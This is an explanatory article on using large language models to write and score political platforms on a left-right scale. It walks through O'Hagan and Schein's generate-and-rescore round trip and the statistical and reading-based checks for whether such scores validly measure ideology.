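# Scoring generated political platforms on a left-right scale with large language models, and testing whether the scores are valid

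## Left-right positions and what makes a measurement valid

Political scientists often sum up the views of a politician, a party or a text as a position on a left-right scale, a single number that is usually negative for the left, positive for the right and zero in the middle. This is called ideological scaling. For decades it relied on records of political behaviour, above all votes in legislatures. Researchers can now give a text to a large language model, a program that writes text in response to a written request, and ask it for a score. They can also ask a model to write the policy platform of a politician at, say, -3. O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, did both and compared the numbers. A platform written by a model in this way is a *generated platform*. The score in the instruction is its *requested score*, and the score a model later assigns to it is its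 *returned score*.

A score is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, in this case ideology. Social scientists developed ways to assess validity long before language models existed. Validity is harder than usual to assess here because "left" and "right" have no fixed meaning. The words go back to the French Revolution, when radicals sat to the left of the president of the National Assembly and royalists to his right. In the United States today, many people use them interchangeably with "liberal" and "conservative", which in turn stand loosely for what Democrats and Republicans tend to believe. The broader term "ideology" has no settled meaning either, and O'Hagan and Schein cite a survey by the political scientist John Gerring that lists hundreds of definitions.

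### Estimating positions before language models

The classic data for measuring left-right positions are roll calls, the records of how each member of a legislature voted on each bill. DW-NOMINATE, a procedure that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s, turns roll calls into a map. According to *About the project* on Voteview, the site that publishes the scores, two legislators are close together on the map when their voting records are similar, and through most of American history the map's main dimension has run from liberal to conservative. A legislator's position on such a map is called an *ideal point*.

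A simpler relative of DW-NOMINATE shows how the estimation works. Vafa, Naidu and Blei (2020), in *Text-Based Ideal Points*, write the probability that lawmaker $i$ votes yea on bill $j$ as

$$P(\text{yea}) = \sigma(\alpha_j + x_i\,\eta_j), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the lawmaker's ideal point, $\eta_j$ is the bill's polarity (which side it appeals to, and how strongly) and $\alpha_j$ is its popularity with everyone. If a bill has polarity 2 and popularity 0, a lawmaker at +1 votes for it with probability 0.88, and one at -1 with probability 0.12. If its popularity is 4 instead, the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.88, so we learn little about anyone's ideology from the vote. The votes are the only data. A statistical procedure finds the values of all three quantities that best fit the votes, and the researcher then names the axis by looking at who is at each end.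 The name calls for some caution because parties also influence how their members vote. *Do the coordinates represent ideology?*, a guide to DW-NOMINATE, calls "ideology scores" an informal description of the results and notes that more formal research often uses the older, more neutral term "ideal point".

Voting records exist only for people who hold office. *Mapping the Ideological Marketplace* (Bonica, 2014) instead uses more than 100 million records of campaign donations. Its scores, known as CFscores, put members of Congress, governors, losing candidates and the donors themselves on one scale, because the same donors give to candidates at many levels of politics.

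Vafa and colleagues' text-based ideal point model (TBIP) uses word counts. It sorts the vocabulary of speeches or tweets into topics, and each author's ideal point $x$ raises or lowers the rate of each word within a topic by a factor of $\exp(x\eta)$, where $\eta$ is now the word's polarity. If a phrase has polarity 0.5, an author at +1 uses it about 1.6 times as often as a neutral author, and an author at -1 about 0.6 times as often. In speeches from the 114th Senate (2015 to 2017), the model linked "background checks" to one end of the gun-control topic and "constitutional rights" to the other. It separated the parties almost completely without using party labels.

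The Manifesto Project is the main resource for party programmes. Its trained coders split each programme into short statements and assign each one to a category of policy goal. The project's right-left index, RILE, is the share of statements in right-wing categories minus the share in left-wing ones. *Hierarchical Structured Model for Fine-to-coarse Manifesto Text Analysis* (2018) calls it the most widely adopted index of its kind. A programme of 100 statements with 30 on the right and 20 on the left scores +10. Adding 100 statements that belong to neither side lowers the score to +5, though the party's positions have not changed. Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*, proposed a scale based on the logarithm of the odds of right against left, which does not change when such statements are added. In expert surveys, researchers ask specialists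 in a country's politics to place its parties on a numbered scale, and average the answers.

### What a language model does with a prompt

A language model is a probability distribution over the next word, given the words before it:

$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_n, w_{n-1}, \dots)$$

Developers fit this distribution to up to trillions of words of text. To produce an answer, the software starts from the *prompt*, the request that the user types, draws a word from the distribution, adds it to the text, and draws again. If the prompt asks for an energy platform at a score of -3, the likely continuations are those that fit the request, given everything in the training text about energy, politicians and the left. The software keeps adding words until the platform is complete.

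A model produces a score the same way it produces any other text. When it returns "-3.0", those characters are a likely continuation of a text that contains a platform and a request for a score. The model does not tally votes or count words. O'Hagan and Schein asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate Senator Bernie Sanders on a scale from -10 to +10, and the reply placed him between about -6 and -8 and mentioned policies he advocates. Asked about a tweet that only announced a run for reelection, the model declined to give a rating. Researchers therefore need a rule for extracting one number from a reply that may contain a range, an explanation or no number at all. Replies are also sampled at random, so the same prompt can yield -3 on one run and -4 on the next.

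Researchers often ask the model to reason before answering, in the simplest case by analyzing the text before scoring it. This technique, known as *chain-of-thought prompting*, can change the score because the model bases the score partly on the analysis it has already written. Many newer models write out such reasoning without being asked.

### Construct, operationalization and reliability

Left-right ideology is a *construct*, an abstraction that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. The procedure they use to infer it is its *operationalization*. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) explain these ideas in *Measurement and Fairness* for computer scientists, who in their view tend to treat the two as the same thing. In one of their examples, income is a convenient proxy for socioeconomic status but understates the status of an artist with a low income and great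 wealth. For a scored platform, the operationalization consists of a particular model, a particular prompt and the rule for reading the reply. Changing any of these changes the instrument, even if the researcher still calls its output "ideology".

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divide the path from idea to number into four levels. The *background concept* is all the meanings that people attach to a word. From these a researcher chooses a *systematized concept*, usually by giving an explicit definition. The *indicators* are the scoring procedure, and the *scores* are its results for particular cases. On this view, a score is valid when it captures the systematized concept, and disputes over the background concept are a separate matter. Suppose a platform calls for high tariffs and a model places it at +4. A critic who thinks tariffs are a left-wing policy may have found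 a fault in the scoring, or may mean something else by "left". Without a stated definition, we can't tell which.

Many prompts never define left and right. O'Hagan and Schein left "left/right" undefined on purpose, because people in conversation manage well enough without definitions, and found that "liberal/conservative" produced almost identical scores. With other labels, such as "libertarian/authoritarian", the scores for a single senator often fell into separate clusters, which frequently disappeared once a longer prompt explained the scale informally. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, argue that a vague prompt lets the model define the concept instead of the researcher, and that the model's definition belongs to no identifiable school or public. O'Hagan and Schein partly concede the point in their conclusion, where they call language models "Zeitgeist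 machines" that reflect what the public believes about a politician more than what is true of him. Generated platforms add a further difficulty, because there is no real politician whose position the score could match. The requested score is an instruction, not a measurement. The most natural construct is probably where people who know American politics would place someone holding those positions, which a study can check.

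*Reliability* is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or changes a detail that should not matter. Jacobs and Wallach start from the measurement of a person's height, where the $n$th reading is

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

the true height plus an error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings closes in on the truth. If the ruler starts an inch too high, the average closes in on a wrong number just as surely. The same holds for asking a model to score one platform a hundred times: averaging removes the scatter and leaves any constant lean to the left or right where it was. For an unreliable measure, Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York City teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next, a swing that his teaching is very unlikely to explain.

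A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Poldrack (2020) points out in *Working with Data* that a personality test that records the same number for every answer would be perfectly reliable. Methodologists disagree about whether a measurement can be valid without being reliable. Adcock and Collier report that some call a measurement valid if it is right on average, however much it scatters, while others hold that a measurement full of random error cannot be valid. The stricter view is more useful for someone who wants to know where a single platform stands.

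### Kinds of validity

*Validity* in the broad sense is the extent to which the numbers capture the construct. Jacobs and Wallach argue that it is always a matter of degree. Researchers have divided the evidence for it into many types, and Adcock and Collier found 37 adjectives used before the word "validity". The table lists the types that matter most for scored platforms. It also includes internal consistency, which is strictly a form of agreement within one source and not a type of validity.

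| Kind of evidence | Question about a scored platform |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the score look plausible to someone who knows the subject? |
| Convergent validity | Does the score agree with other accepted measurements of left-right position, such as the ratings of trained readers? |
| Criterion validity | Does the score agree with one particular measurement that researchers treat as the standard? |
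| Discriminant validity | Does the score stay put when a party name or the tone changes and the policies do not? |
| Content validity | Does the scoring take in everything that belongs to left-right ideology, and leave out what does not? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores fit what earlier research has established about ideology? |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict something that played no part in the scoring, such as which politicians would endorse the platform? |
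| Internal consistency | Does a model place the platform near the score for which it, or another copy of it, wrote the text? |

Researchers use these labels inconsistently. O'Hagan and Schein compare the model's scores for senators with DW-NOMINATE, CFscores and TBIP. They call this a test of "convergent validity" in their introduction, citing Jacobs and Wallach, but "criterion validity" in the section that reports the comparison, citing Adcock and Collier. Both names are defensible, because Adcock and Collier treat criterion validation as the special case of convergent validation in which one measure serves as the reference for the others, and O'Hagan and Schein regard the three older scores as "ground truth", though only loosely. The use of "construct validity" varies even more. In psychological testing it came to cover all the evidence for validity together, and Jacobs and Wallach use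 it that way. Political scientists often reserve it for checking scores against an established causal claim, listed in the table as hypothesis validity. Some papers, including *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022), require predictive validity to concern a later event, but Jacobs and Wallach do not. In psychological testing, "internal consistency" refers to agreement among the items of one test, whereas in work on language models it refers to agreement among a model's own judgements.

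The kinds of evidence also differ in how much they can prove. Face validity is mainly useful for detecting bad scores, since an implausible score is good reason for doubt but a plausible one rules out very little. Plausibility also depends on who is judging. Flentje, König and Marbach (2017), in *Replication data for: Assessing the validity of the manifesto common space scores*, note that RILE, an older measure, makes parties appear to leapfrog one another on the left-right scale over time, which they call implausible.

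Agreement with another measure is stronger evidence, provided that the other measure is sound. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between two instruments can give a false sense of security when they share a flaw. Two language models trained on much the same text could agree for that reason alone. Adcock and Collier add that two measures can correlate highly because both capture some other concept. For American politics, the obvious candidate is party. A model that only recognised Democratic and Republican phrasing would agree quite well with any measure of ideology, because the parties stand so far apart. Tests of discriminant validity are meant to catch this. Since ideology and party really are related, these tests should check whether the scores are more strongly related to party than they should be.

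Hypothesis validity also involves a circularity. Adcock and Collier point out that researchers who assume a claim is true in order to check a measure cannot then use that measure as evidence for the claim.

### Correlation and error

Most of these checks compare two columns of numbers, mainly using two statistics. The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, from -1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (a perfect rising line). The *mean error* is the average distance between the two numbers in each pair, ignoring which is larger.

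Requested and returned scores can be highly correlated without matching. Suppose that four platforms have requested scores of -6, -2, 2 and 6, and returned scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6. The pairs lie exactly on a line, so the correlation is 1, but the returned scores are on average 3 points too high, and the platform written for the far left is scored at the centre. These scores are good enough for ranking the platforms but not for deciding whether one is moderate. Desai and colleagues raise a related complaint about published studies, where measures of association such as Pearson's correlation can hide bias.

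Correlation is also easily inflated when the data fall into two camps. Suppose three left-wing platforms have positions of -8, -6 and -4, three right-wing ones have positions of 4, 6 and 8, and a model scores them -4, -6, -8 and 8, 6, 4. The model separates the camps correctly but reverses the order within each. The correlation across all six platforms is 0.86, which most readers would consider good, but within each camp it is -1. For this reason, careful studies of American politics also report the *within-party correlation*, the correlation among members of a single party.

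## Generating platforms and scoring them: the procedure and its results

To produce and score platforms, O'Hagan and Schein go from a number to a text and back to a number. This *round trip*, which section 4 of their paper describes, has four steps:

1. A model scores the members of the 114th US Senate.
2. The researchers put this one list of names and scores into the prompt of every later query.
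3. For each of 18 policy issues, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo writes the position of a politician at one of the scores on the list.
4. A model with the same list in its prompt scores the text.

### Why every prompt contains the same list

On the list, Donald Trump scores 7.5; Joe Donnelly, a moderate Democrat from Indiana, scores -2.5; and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts scores -7.5. The list extends slightly beyond the Senate, since Trump never served there.

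The list clarifies a request for "a politician at -2.5", which could otherwise mean a centrist with a slight lean or a fairly typical Democrat. With the list in the prompt, the request amounts to asking for someone like Donnelly, who is left of centre but far less so than Warren. Putting examples with known scores into a prompt is called *anchoring*, and the examples are *anchors*.

Using one fixed list also removes a source of noise. Because models sample their replies at random, a new list for every query might put Donnelly at -2 when the model writes and at -3.5 when it scores. The requested and returned scores would then differ even if the writing and scoring were flawless. O'Hagan and Schein reduced the randomness in the Senate scores themselves by setting the *temperature* to 0.2. At temperature $T$, the software replaces each candidate's probability $p_i$ with

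$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If a model chooses -3 with probability 0.6 and -4 with probability 0.4, a temperature of 0.2 changes the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12. The model then gives its most likely answer more often, whether or not that answer is right. The paper's appendix gives this temperature and the prompt for the senators, but neither the temperature nor the prompt for the platforms.

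A later experiment helps explain why anchors might matter. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models about eight parties in Japan and South Korea and ten policy issues, and checked the answers against the Manifesto Project's coding. Some prompts asked how much one party emphasised an issue, on a four-level scale. Others asked which of a country's four parties emphasised it most. The models named the right party 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best fixed guess. They gave the right level for a single party only 22.4% of the time, worse than the 37.9% they would have scored by always answering "not a stated priority". When the prompt included the true levels of all four parties, accuracy on the levels rose to 95.6%.

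That last figure is weaker support for anchoring than it looks. The prompt in that experiment contained the answer, whereas the Senate list contains only other people's scores, and the model still has to work out where a new text belongs among them. The experiment also measured how much parties emphasise an issue, not which side they take. I think the finding on ordering is more relevant, because a long list of scored politicians turns placing a text into something close to an ordering task, such as judging whether a platform is to the left of Donnelly and to the right of Warren.

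However, any error in the list affects both halves of the round trip. If the model had placed every politician 2 points too far to the right, Donnelly would be at -0.5. A request for -0.5 would then produce a platform that suits Donnelly. A model with the same list would score that platform at about -0.5, so the two numbers would agree just as well as before.

### The trade-policy example

The paper follows one trade policy platform through the whole procedure. The requested score is -2.5, the same as Donnelly's. GPT-4 Turbo reasons about the position and then writes it. To score the platform, a model receives it along with the list, reasons about the text, and returns a score of -3.0.

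The prompts call for chain-of-thought reasoning before the model writes a platform and before it gives a score. When writing, for example, the model can work out which views on trade fit a moderate Democrat before it chooses any wording.

The returned score is half a point from the requested one, on a scale from -10 to +10. It falls between Donnelly and Warren, much closer to Donnelly. One way to judge the miss is to compare it with the size of the request. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) does this for a different task, in which models rewrite texts to make them, for example, more formal or harder to read. Its measure of *miscalibration* divides the overshoot or undershoot by the amount of change the user asked for. Measured from the centre of the scale, the trade platform overshoots by 0.5 on a request of 2.5, or 20%. The same half-point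 on a request for -7.5 would be less than 7%. Small misses therefore matter most for moderate politicians, because half a point can be a large part of their distance from the centre.

According to O'Hagan and Schein's figure captions, gpt-4-turbo both writes and scores the platforms. When they write that "another model" scores the platform, they seem to mean a new conversation with the same model, which starts with the list and doesn't include the earlier request. They use "each subsequent model" in the same sense.

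The model must score the platform in a new conversation, because in the original one it could repeat the -2.5 from the instruction. The scoring prompt should also leave out the reasoning that came before the finished platform, since it might mention the requested score or Donnelly's name. Even in a new conversation, the scorer isn't independent, because the platform and its score both reflect what the same model learned about moderate Democrats' views on trade.

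### Putting politicians and texts on one scale

The list contains people, but the model has to score a text. The procedure assumes that both can be placed on the same scale, so that a score of -2.5 means the same for Donnelly as for a few paragraphs on trade.

This assumption is questionable because a politician's score sums up a career and covers many issues, whereas each platform covers one. Donnelly opposed abortion, which was unusual for a Democratic senator, so a platform on abortion that suited him would be well to the right of -2.5. A request for "the position of a politician at -2.5" could mean what such a politician would say about the issue, or a position on the issue that is itself at -2.5. The two are probably close for most issues.

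Another reason trade is a hard case is that platforms from opposite ends of the scale could reject the same agreement. Warren and Trump are 15 points apart on the list, but both opposed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries. A model would have to tell such platforms apart by their reasons, such as labour standards or national sovereignty, or by their style. A close match between requested and returned scores on trade may therefore depend as much on how the platforms argue as on what they propose.

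Anchoring the scale with texts avoids part of the problem, because nobody has to assume that a person's score carries over to a text. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) has a scoring prompt that does this, meant for judging the slant of a model's answers. The judging model reads a left-wing text and a right-wing text, analyses the bias in each, analyses the answer, and then scores the answer from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the answer is about as left-wing as the left-wing text, 3 means it is balanced between the two, and 5 means it is about as right-wing as the right-wing text.

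But the scale is coarser and depends heavily on the two chosen texts. An answer further left than the left-wing anchor still gets a 1, and with milder anchors the same answers would move towards the ends of the scale. Researchers would also need a suitable pair of texts for each subject, whereas the Senate list works for all 18 issues.

*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence that language models represent political views along a common dimension. Kim, Evans and Schein found that political perspectives are arranged linearly in models' activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text, with similar perspectives closer together. This makes it more plausible that a model can relate a senator's views to a passage of text, but it does not show that the model reports both on the same numerical scale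 when someone asks for a score.

### How to read returned scores against requested scores

A *regression* fits a straight line to the pairs of scores:

$$\text{returned} = a + b \times \text{requested}$$

The usual method chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope $b$ is the average change in the returned score when the requested score rises by one point. The intercept $a$ is the returned score that the line predicts for a requested score of 0. In a perfect round trip, every point would lie on a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The table shows other possibilities.

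| Slope | Intercept | Returned scores for requests of -8, 0 and 8 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | -8, 0, 8 | The scores match |
| 0.5 | 0 | -4, 0, 4 | Compression: extreme requests come back as moderate scores |
| 1 | -2 | -10, -2, 6 | Every score is 2 points too far to the left |
| 0.5 | -2 | -6, -2, 2 | Compression and a lean to the left |
| 0 | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | The request makes no difference |

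*Compression* means a slope between 0 and 1. It can be severe even when the correlation is perfect: in the earlier example, where requests for -6, -2, 2 and 6 came back as 0, 2, 4 and 6, the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is 3. Slope and correlation are related by

$$b = r\,\frac{s_y}{s_x}$$

where $r$ is the correlation and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations (a measure of spread) of the requested and returned scores. Unlike the correlation, the slope depends on how widely the returned scores spread compared with the requested ones.

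A regression cannot tell us whether the writing or the scoring caused the compression. In a simple model without noise, a request for $x$ produces a platform whose real position is $t = a_w + b_w x$, and the scorer returns $y = a_s + b_s t$. Putting these together gives

$$y = (a_s + b_s a_w) + b_s b_w\,x$$

The slope is the product of two slopes, one for writing the platforms and one for scoring them. A slope of 0.64 could mean that writing and scoring each shrink distances to 0.8 of their correct size, or that scoring is perfect and writing shrinks them to 0.64. A slope of 1 could come from platforms that are only half as extreme as requested and a scorer that doubles every distance from the centre. Distinguishing these cases requires a separate measurement of the platforms, for example by human readers.

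Chang and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the rewritten texts with fixed formulas, so that scoring errors could not be mistaken for writing errors. They tested GPT-4 Turbo and many other models. Median miscalibration, where 0 is perfect, was 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. They had expected part of this error because their prompts used "slightly" and "much", which a model may apply differently than the researchers intended. Numerical anchors should reduce this ambiguity.

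They also found *side effects*, or unrequested changes. Even in the best case, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, a median of 0.718 of the total change was unrequested. For example, a model might make a text longer when the user only wanted it to be more formal. Similarly, if a model makes far-left and far-right platforms angrier as well as more extreme, a scorer could rely on the anger and still return a score close to the one requested.

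### Results for the 18 issues

The regression slopes were positive for all 18 issues, so on every issue, platforms for politicians further to the right tended to get scores further to the right. If the requested position had no effect on the scores and the issues were independent, the probability of 18 positive slopes would be about 1 in 262,000, the same as getting 18 heads in a row.

However, a model could get a positive slope just by recognising the party. If it returned -6 for every Democratic platform and 6 for every Republican one, its slope would be 0.93 across requested scores of -8, -6, -4, 4, 6 and 8, but 0 within each party.

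O'Hagan and Schein report high correlations across the two parties together and among Republicans. Among Democrats, the correlations were weak on some issues, including anti-corruption and global women's issues. They give the values for individual issues only in a figure, which compares requested and returned scores for each issue. The paper also includes sample platforms, including ones on climate and drugs.

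The high correlations among Republicans are the best part of this result, because recognising the party would not be enough to produce them. The weak ones among Democrats have several possible explanations. One is statistical. With a slope of 1 and random errors that have a standard deviation $s_e$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{s_x}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_e^2}}$$

With errors of 1.5 points, requested scores with a standard deviation of 6 would give a correlation of 0.97. Within a party, where the standard deviation might be only 1.5, the same errors would reduce the correlation to 0.71. If the Democrats on the list have similar scores, their correlations will be lower even though the model is equally accurate.

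Bunching can't fully explain the weaker result for anti-corruption, because the requested scores for all the issues come from the same list. Apart from chance differences in which scores came up, their spread among Democrats should be about the same for anti-corruption as for the issues with better results. The difference in results must come more from the platforms or from how the model scores them.

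The correlation may also be weak because Democrats do not disagree much about these subjects. A moderate and a progressive might both call for stricter disclosure rules and more money for investigators. A model that wrote nearly identical platforms for them would then be describing the party correctly, and the scorer would have almost no difference to detect. But the correlation would also be weak if moderates and progressives did differ and GPT-4 Turbo gave both a standard Democratic position, or if the platforms differed and the scorer missed it. Human ratings could show whether the platforms differ, but checking whether they describe the party correctly would also require comparing them with what Democratic politicians have proposed.

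### Whether the results hold for newer models

Researchers can no longer repeat the experiment with the original model, GPT-4 Turbo, through OpenAI's standard service. The company's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for the preview versions and 23 October 2026 for the general version. In November 2026 OpenAI no longer listed GPT-4 Turbo among its upcoming shutdowns, and many of the replacements it recommended for other old models were from the GPT-6 series. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026.

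No published study appears to have repeated the full round trip with a model from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have studied generation and scoring separately, on somewhat different tasks.

The closest study to the generation step tests whether models adopt a requested ideology. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, descriptions of 12 political personas. The personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, social libertarian and social authoritarian), each at three strengths from moderate to radical. The models answered 70 questionnaire items rather than writing platforms. They did so ten times for each persona and ten times with no persona, giving 63,700 answers in May 2026.

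The persona explained about 88% of the variance in economic positions and 93% in social positions, while differences between models explained less than 3%. The researchers note that the persona figures are high partly by design, because they chose the personas to cover the whole political range. The small differences between models are more informative, since a model that did not follow the instructions would have stood out. So newer models still follow political instructions, at least in questionnaires.

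Models do not always follow the strongest instructions. Under the most radical left-wing personas, some models stopped moving further left or moved back. If platforms behave the same way, a request for -9 may produce a text no further left than a request for -6. A linear regression would show this only as a slightly lower slope, so the plotted points are worth checking too.

Bućan and colleagues also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether models are easier to steer to the left or to the right. The answer depends on where a model starts. Suppose a model's position is -3 when no ideology is requested, 5 when the request is for 8, and -7 when the request is for -8. The model moves 8 points for the right-wing request and only 4 for the left-wing one, which makes it look easier to steer to the right. But it ends 3 points short of the right-wing target and 1 point short of the left-wing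 one, which suggests the opposite. The regression describes both requests with one line, with a slope of 0.75 and an intercept of -1, and does not use the starting point.

That starting point is often on the left. David Rozado, who studies political bias in language models, had models write policy recommendations and used automated labelling to sort them into left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. Every conversational model's recommendations were predominantly left-leaning. Base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants, also leaned left, but generally less. Two models built to have a political slant, RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT, wrote recommendations that mostly matched the intended slant. This suggests that a model can write for either side, but an automated labeller has the same weakness as the scorer in the round trip. Without an outside check,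 we can't tell how much of the lean is in the texts and how much is in the labels.

More recent work on scoring uses current models and real texts. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) compares a scoring system called JEV with two language models, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B. The texts include 18,263 sentences from 18 British party manifestos published between 1987 and 2010, and 429 sentences from 36 European Parliament speeches on coal subsidies. The benchmark is expert coding for the manifestos and crowd workers' ratings for the speeches.

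In this method, the language models score each sentence from 0 to 100, or reply "NA" if it has no relevant political content, and the document's position is the average of the numerical scores. A manifesto with ten sentences at 80, ten at 40 and any number of irrelevant ones would get a 60. Every relevant sentence counts equally, so a passing remark has the same weight as the party's main promise. In the round trip, the model instead reads the whole platform and returns one number, without instructions on how to weigh the parts. This leaves room for good judgement but makes it harder to find out where a wrong score came from.

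## Reading the platforms: face validity and resemblance to real political text

O'Hagan and Schein print four generated platforms in full, two on climate and two on drugs and crime. Reading them is the simplest check of face validity, because anyone who follows American politics can judge whether the texts fit their scores.

| Platform | Requested score | Returned score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
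| Climate, left | -4.5 | -7.0 | -2.5 |
| Climate, right | 4.5 | 2.0 | -2.5 |
| Drugs and crime, near the centre | -1.0 | -6.0 | -5.0 |
| Drugs and crime, left | -6.0 | -6.0 | 0 |

### What the four platforms propose

The left-wing climate platform calls for regulation, a price on carbon emissions, help for workers who leave the fossil fuel industries, and a return to international climate agreements. The right-wing one relies on tax credits and private investment, continues domestic fossil fuel production, and opposes measures that would eliminate many jobs or raise energy prices. O'Hagan and Schein write that the pair has "a degree of face validity", which is hard to dispute, since any reader could tell which platform is which.

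The exact scores are harder to judge. The right-wing platform accepts the move to cleaner energy but wants it to be gradual. On a list that has Trump at 7.5, a reader could reasonably put this text closer to the centre than 4.5, so the returned score of 2.0 may be the better one. The left-wing platform scored -7.0, half a point from Elizabeth Warren, but a carbon price and clean-energy subsidies had support well beyond the left of her party, so here the scoring looks like the weaker step. The word "rejoin" is also odd because it fits a politician writing after the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris climate agreement, and the senators on the list served from 2015 to 2017.

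The drugs platforms are much more alike. Both would put treatment ahead of prison, decriminalize some drug use or possession, and help offenders return to society. The platform for -6.0 would also end mandatory minimum sentences, move money away from enforcement, and add oversight to reduce racial disparities. It is longer, at about 105 words to 64. But the most radical proposal may be in the platform for -1.0, which would decriminalize "certain drugs", while the other limits this to small amounts for personal use.

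This pair is hard to explain by saying that Democrats differ little on some issues. A score of -1.0 is to the right of Joe Donnelly's -2.5. A Democrat there might propose drug courts and more treatment, while keeping possession a crime and spending more on police work against traffickers, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote nothing like that.

The scores alone are not enough to distinguish a writing error from a scoring error, but reading the platforms helps. The texts suggest that the error was mostly in the writing. A score of -6.0 is defensible for a platform that calls for decriminalization, whatever score the prompt requested. The scoring was perhaps a little insensitive too, because it gave no weight to the extra demands in the longer platform.

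### The arithmetic of the four pairs

The correlation between requested and returned scores is 0.90 across the four pairs. But the returned scores average 2.5 points to the left of the requested ones, and none is to the right. The two climate platforms are 9 points apart in both the requested and returned scores, so both moved left by the same amount.

The high correlation depends almost entirely on the one right-wing platform. Among the three left-wing platforms, the correlation is about 0.2, so in these examples the scores mainly separate left from right.

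However, the four printed examples are not a random sample. O'Hagan and Schein chose the climate pair to show platforms that the model could tell apart and the drugs pair to show platforms that it could not. They also report that many of the regression lines for the 18 issues are close to the diagonal, which is hard to reconcile with a general lean of 2.5 points. The trade platform from the previous section was also scored half a point too far to the left, so there may be a smaller lean. But four misses would all fall on the same side one time in eight even if each were equally likely to go in either direction.

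### Why plausible text is weak evidence

Fluent text looks plausible even when its content is wrong. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) took questions from thirty episodes of the BBC debate programme *Question Time* and had ChatGPT answer them in the role of the politicians and other guests who had appeared. They then asked 948 people from a cross-section of British society to rate the real and generated answers.

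Participants found the generated answers more authentic than the real ones, by 0.66 standard deviations when they saw one answer at a time and by 0.22 when they compared the two side by side. Yet they judged about half of the generated answers to differ in content from what the person had really said, and only about a third to be similar. Authenticity ratings had almost no relationship with similarity of content (a correlation of -0.16). So if a generated platform sounds like a moderate Democrat, that is poor evidence that a moderate Democrat would hold its positions.

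The ratings did carry some information, though. When Herbold and colleagues attributed real answers to randomly chosen speakers, participants rated them 0.46 standard deviations less authentic than correctly attributed answers. People can notice a gross mismatch between a speaker and a text, but they are much worse at noticing that a fitting text is inauthentic.

Readers who know the intended score also look for signs that confirm it. Someone who knows that the prompt asked for -1.0 may take "prevention" as a sign of moderation and overlook the decriminalization. Such reading may catch few errors, as an audit of TwinViews-13k, a set of 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, shows. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) built the set in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, and two of them read random samples of the pairs, looking for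 statements that were not political or that took the wrong side. They found none. They then had a small language model estimate how liberal or conservative each statement was, and read the ones that fitted their label worst. A few clearly did not fit their label, while others expressed a view that fitted it in the other side's style, such as a case for school choice in a register more typical of the left.

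A blind reading avoids much of this. It could go as follows:

1. A colleague draws platforms at random from all issues and scores, removes the requested and returned scores, and mixes in real statements by politicians on the same issues.
2. The reader, who has the same list of senators as the model, writes down a score for every text before seeing any other number.
3. The reader also gets pairs of platforms on one issue and decides which is further left. Some pairs have the same requested score, which shows how often the reader sees a difference that nobody asked for.
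4. At the end, the reader sees platforms with a stated score and rates how well they fit it. Half of the stated scores are wrong, as in Herbold and colleagues' control. If the wrong scores seem to fit just as well, the ratings of plausibility carry no information.

Even a small exercise like this would be informative, because someone guessing would get nine or more of ten pairs right only about 1% of the time. But a single researcher's reading reflects that person's politics, which is a reason to recruit several readers, as the studies of human agreement do.

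### How generated political text differs from real text

A platform can seem plausible to a reader and still differ from what politicians write. This matters because the round trip tests the scoring only on model-written text.

Generated political text tends to be more uniform than real political text. In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each write 3,000 imitation tweets for Donald Trump and 3,000 for Barack Obama. The *type-token ratio*, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, was about 0.09 for both politicians' real tweets and between 0.011 and 0.028 for the imitations. Trump's real tweets contained about 5,000 different words out of 56,000, while Gemini's imitations of him contained only about 630 out of 57,000. Part of the gap probably comes from the design, since the models answered one short prompt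 template thousands of times, always on economics or healthcare. But researchers also use repeated short prompts to produce platforms in bulk.

Other results seem to show the opposite. Herbold and colleagues found that the generated answers had a more varied vocabulary than the real ones. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025), which simulated Reddit comments on the 2016 American election, found a lower type-token ratio in real comments from the Trump forum than in generated ones. It also found few large differences in surface features, although the *embeddings* of the real and generated comments (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) formed separate clusters.

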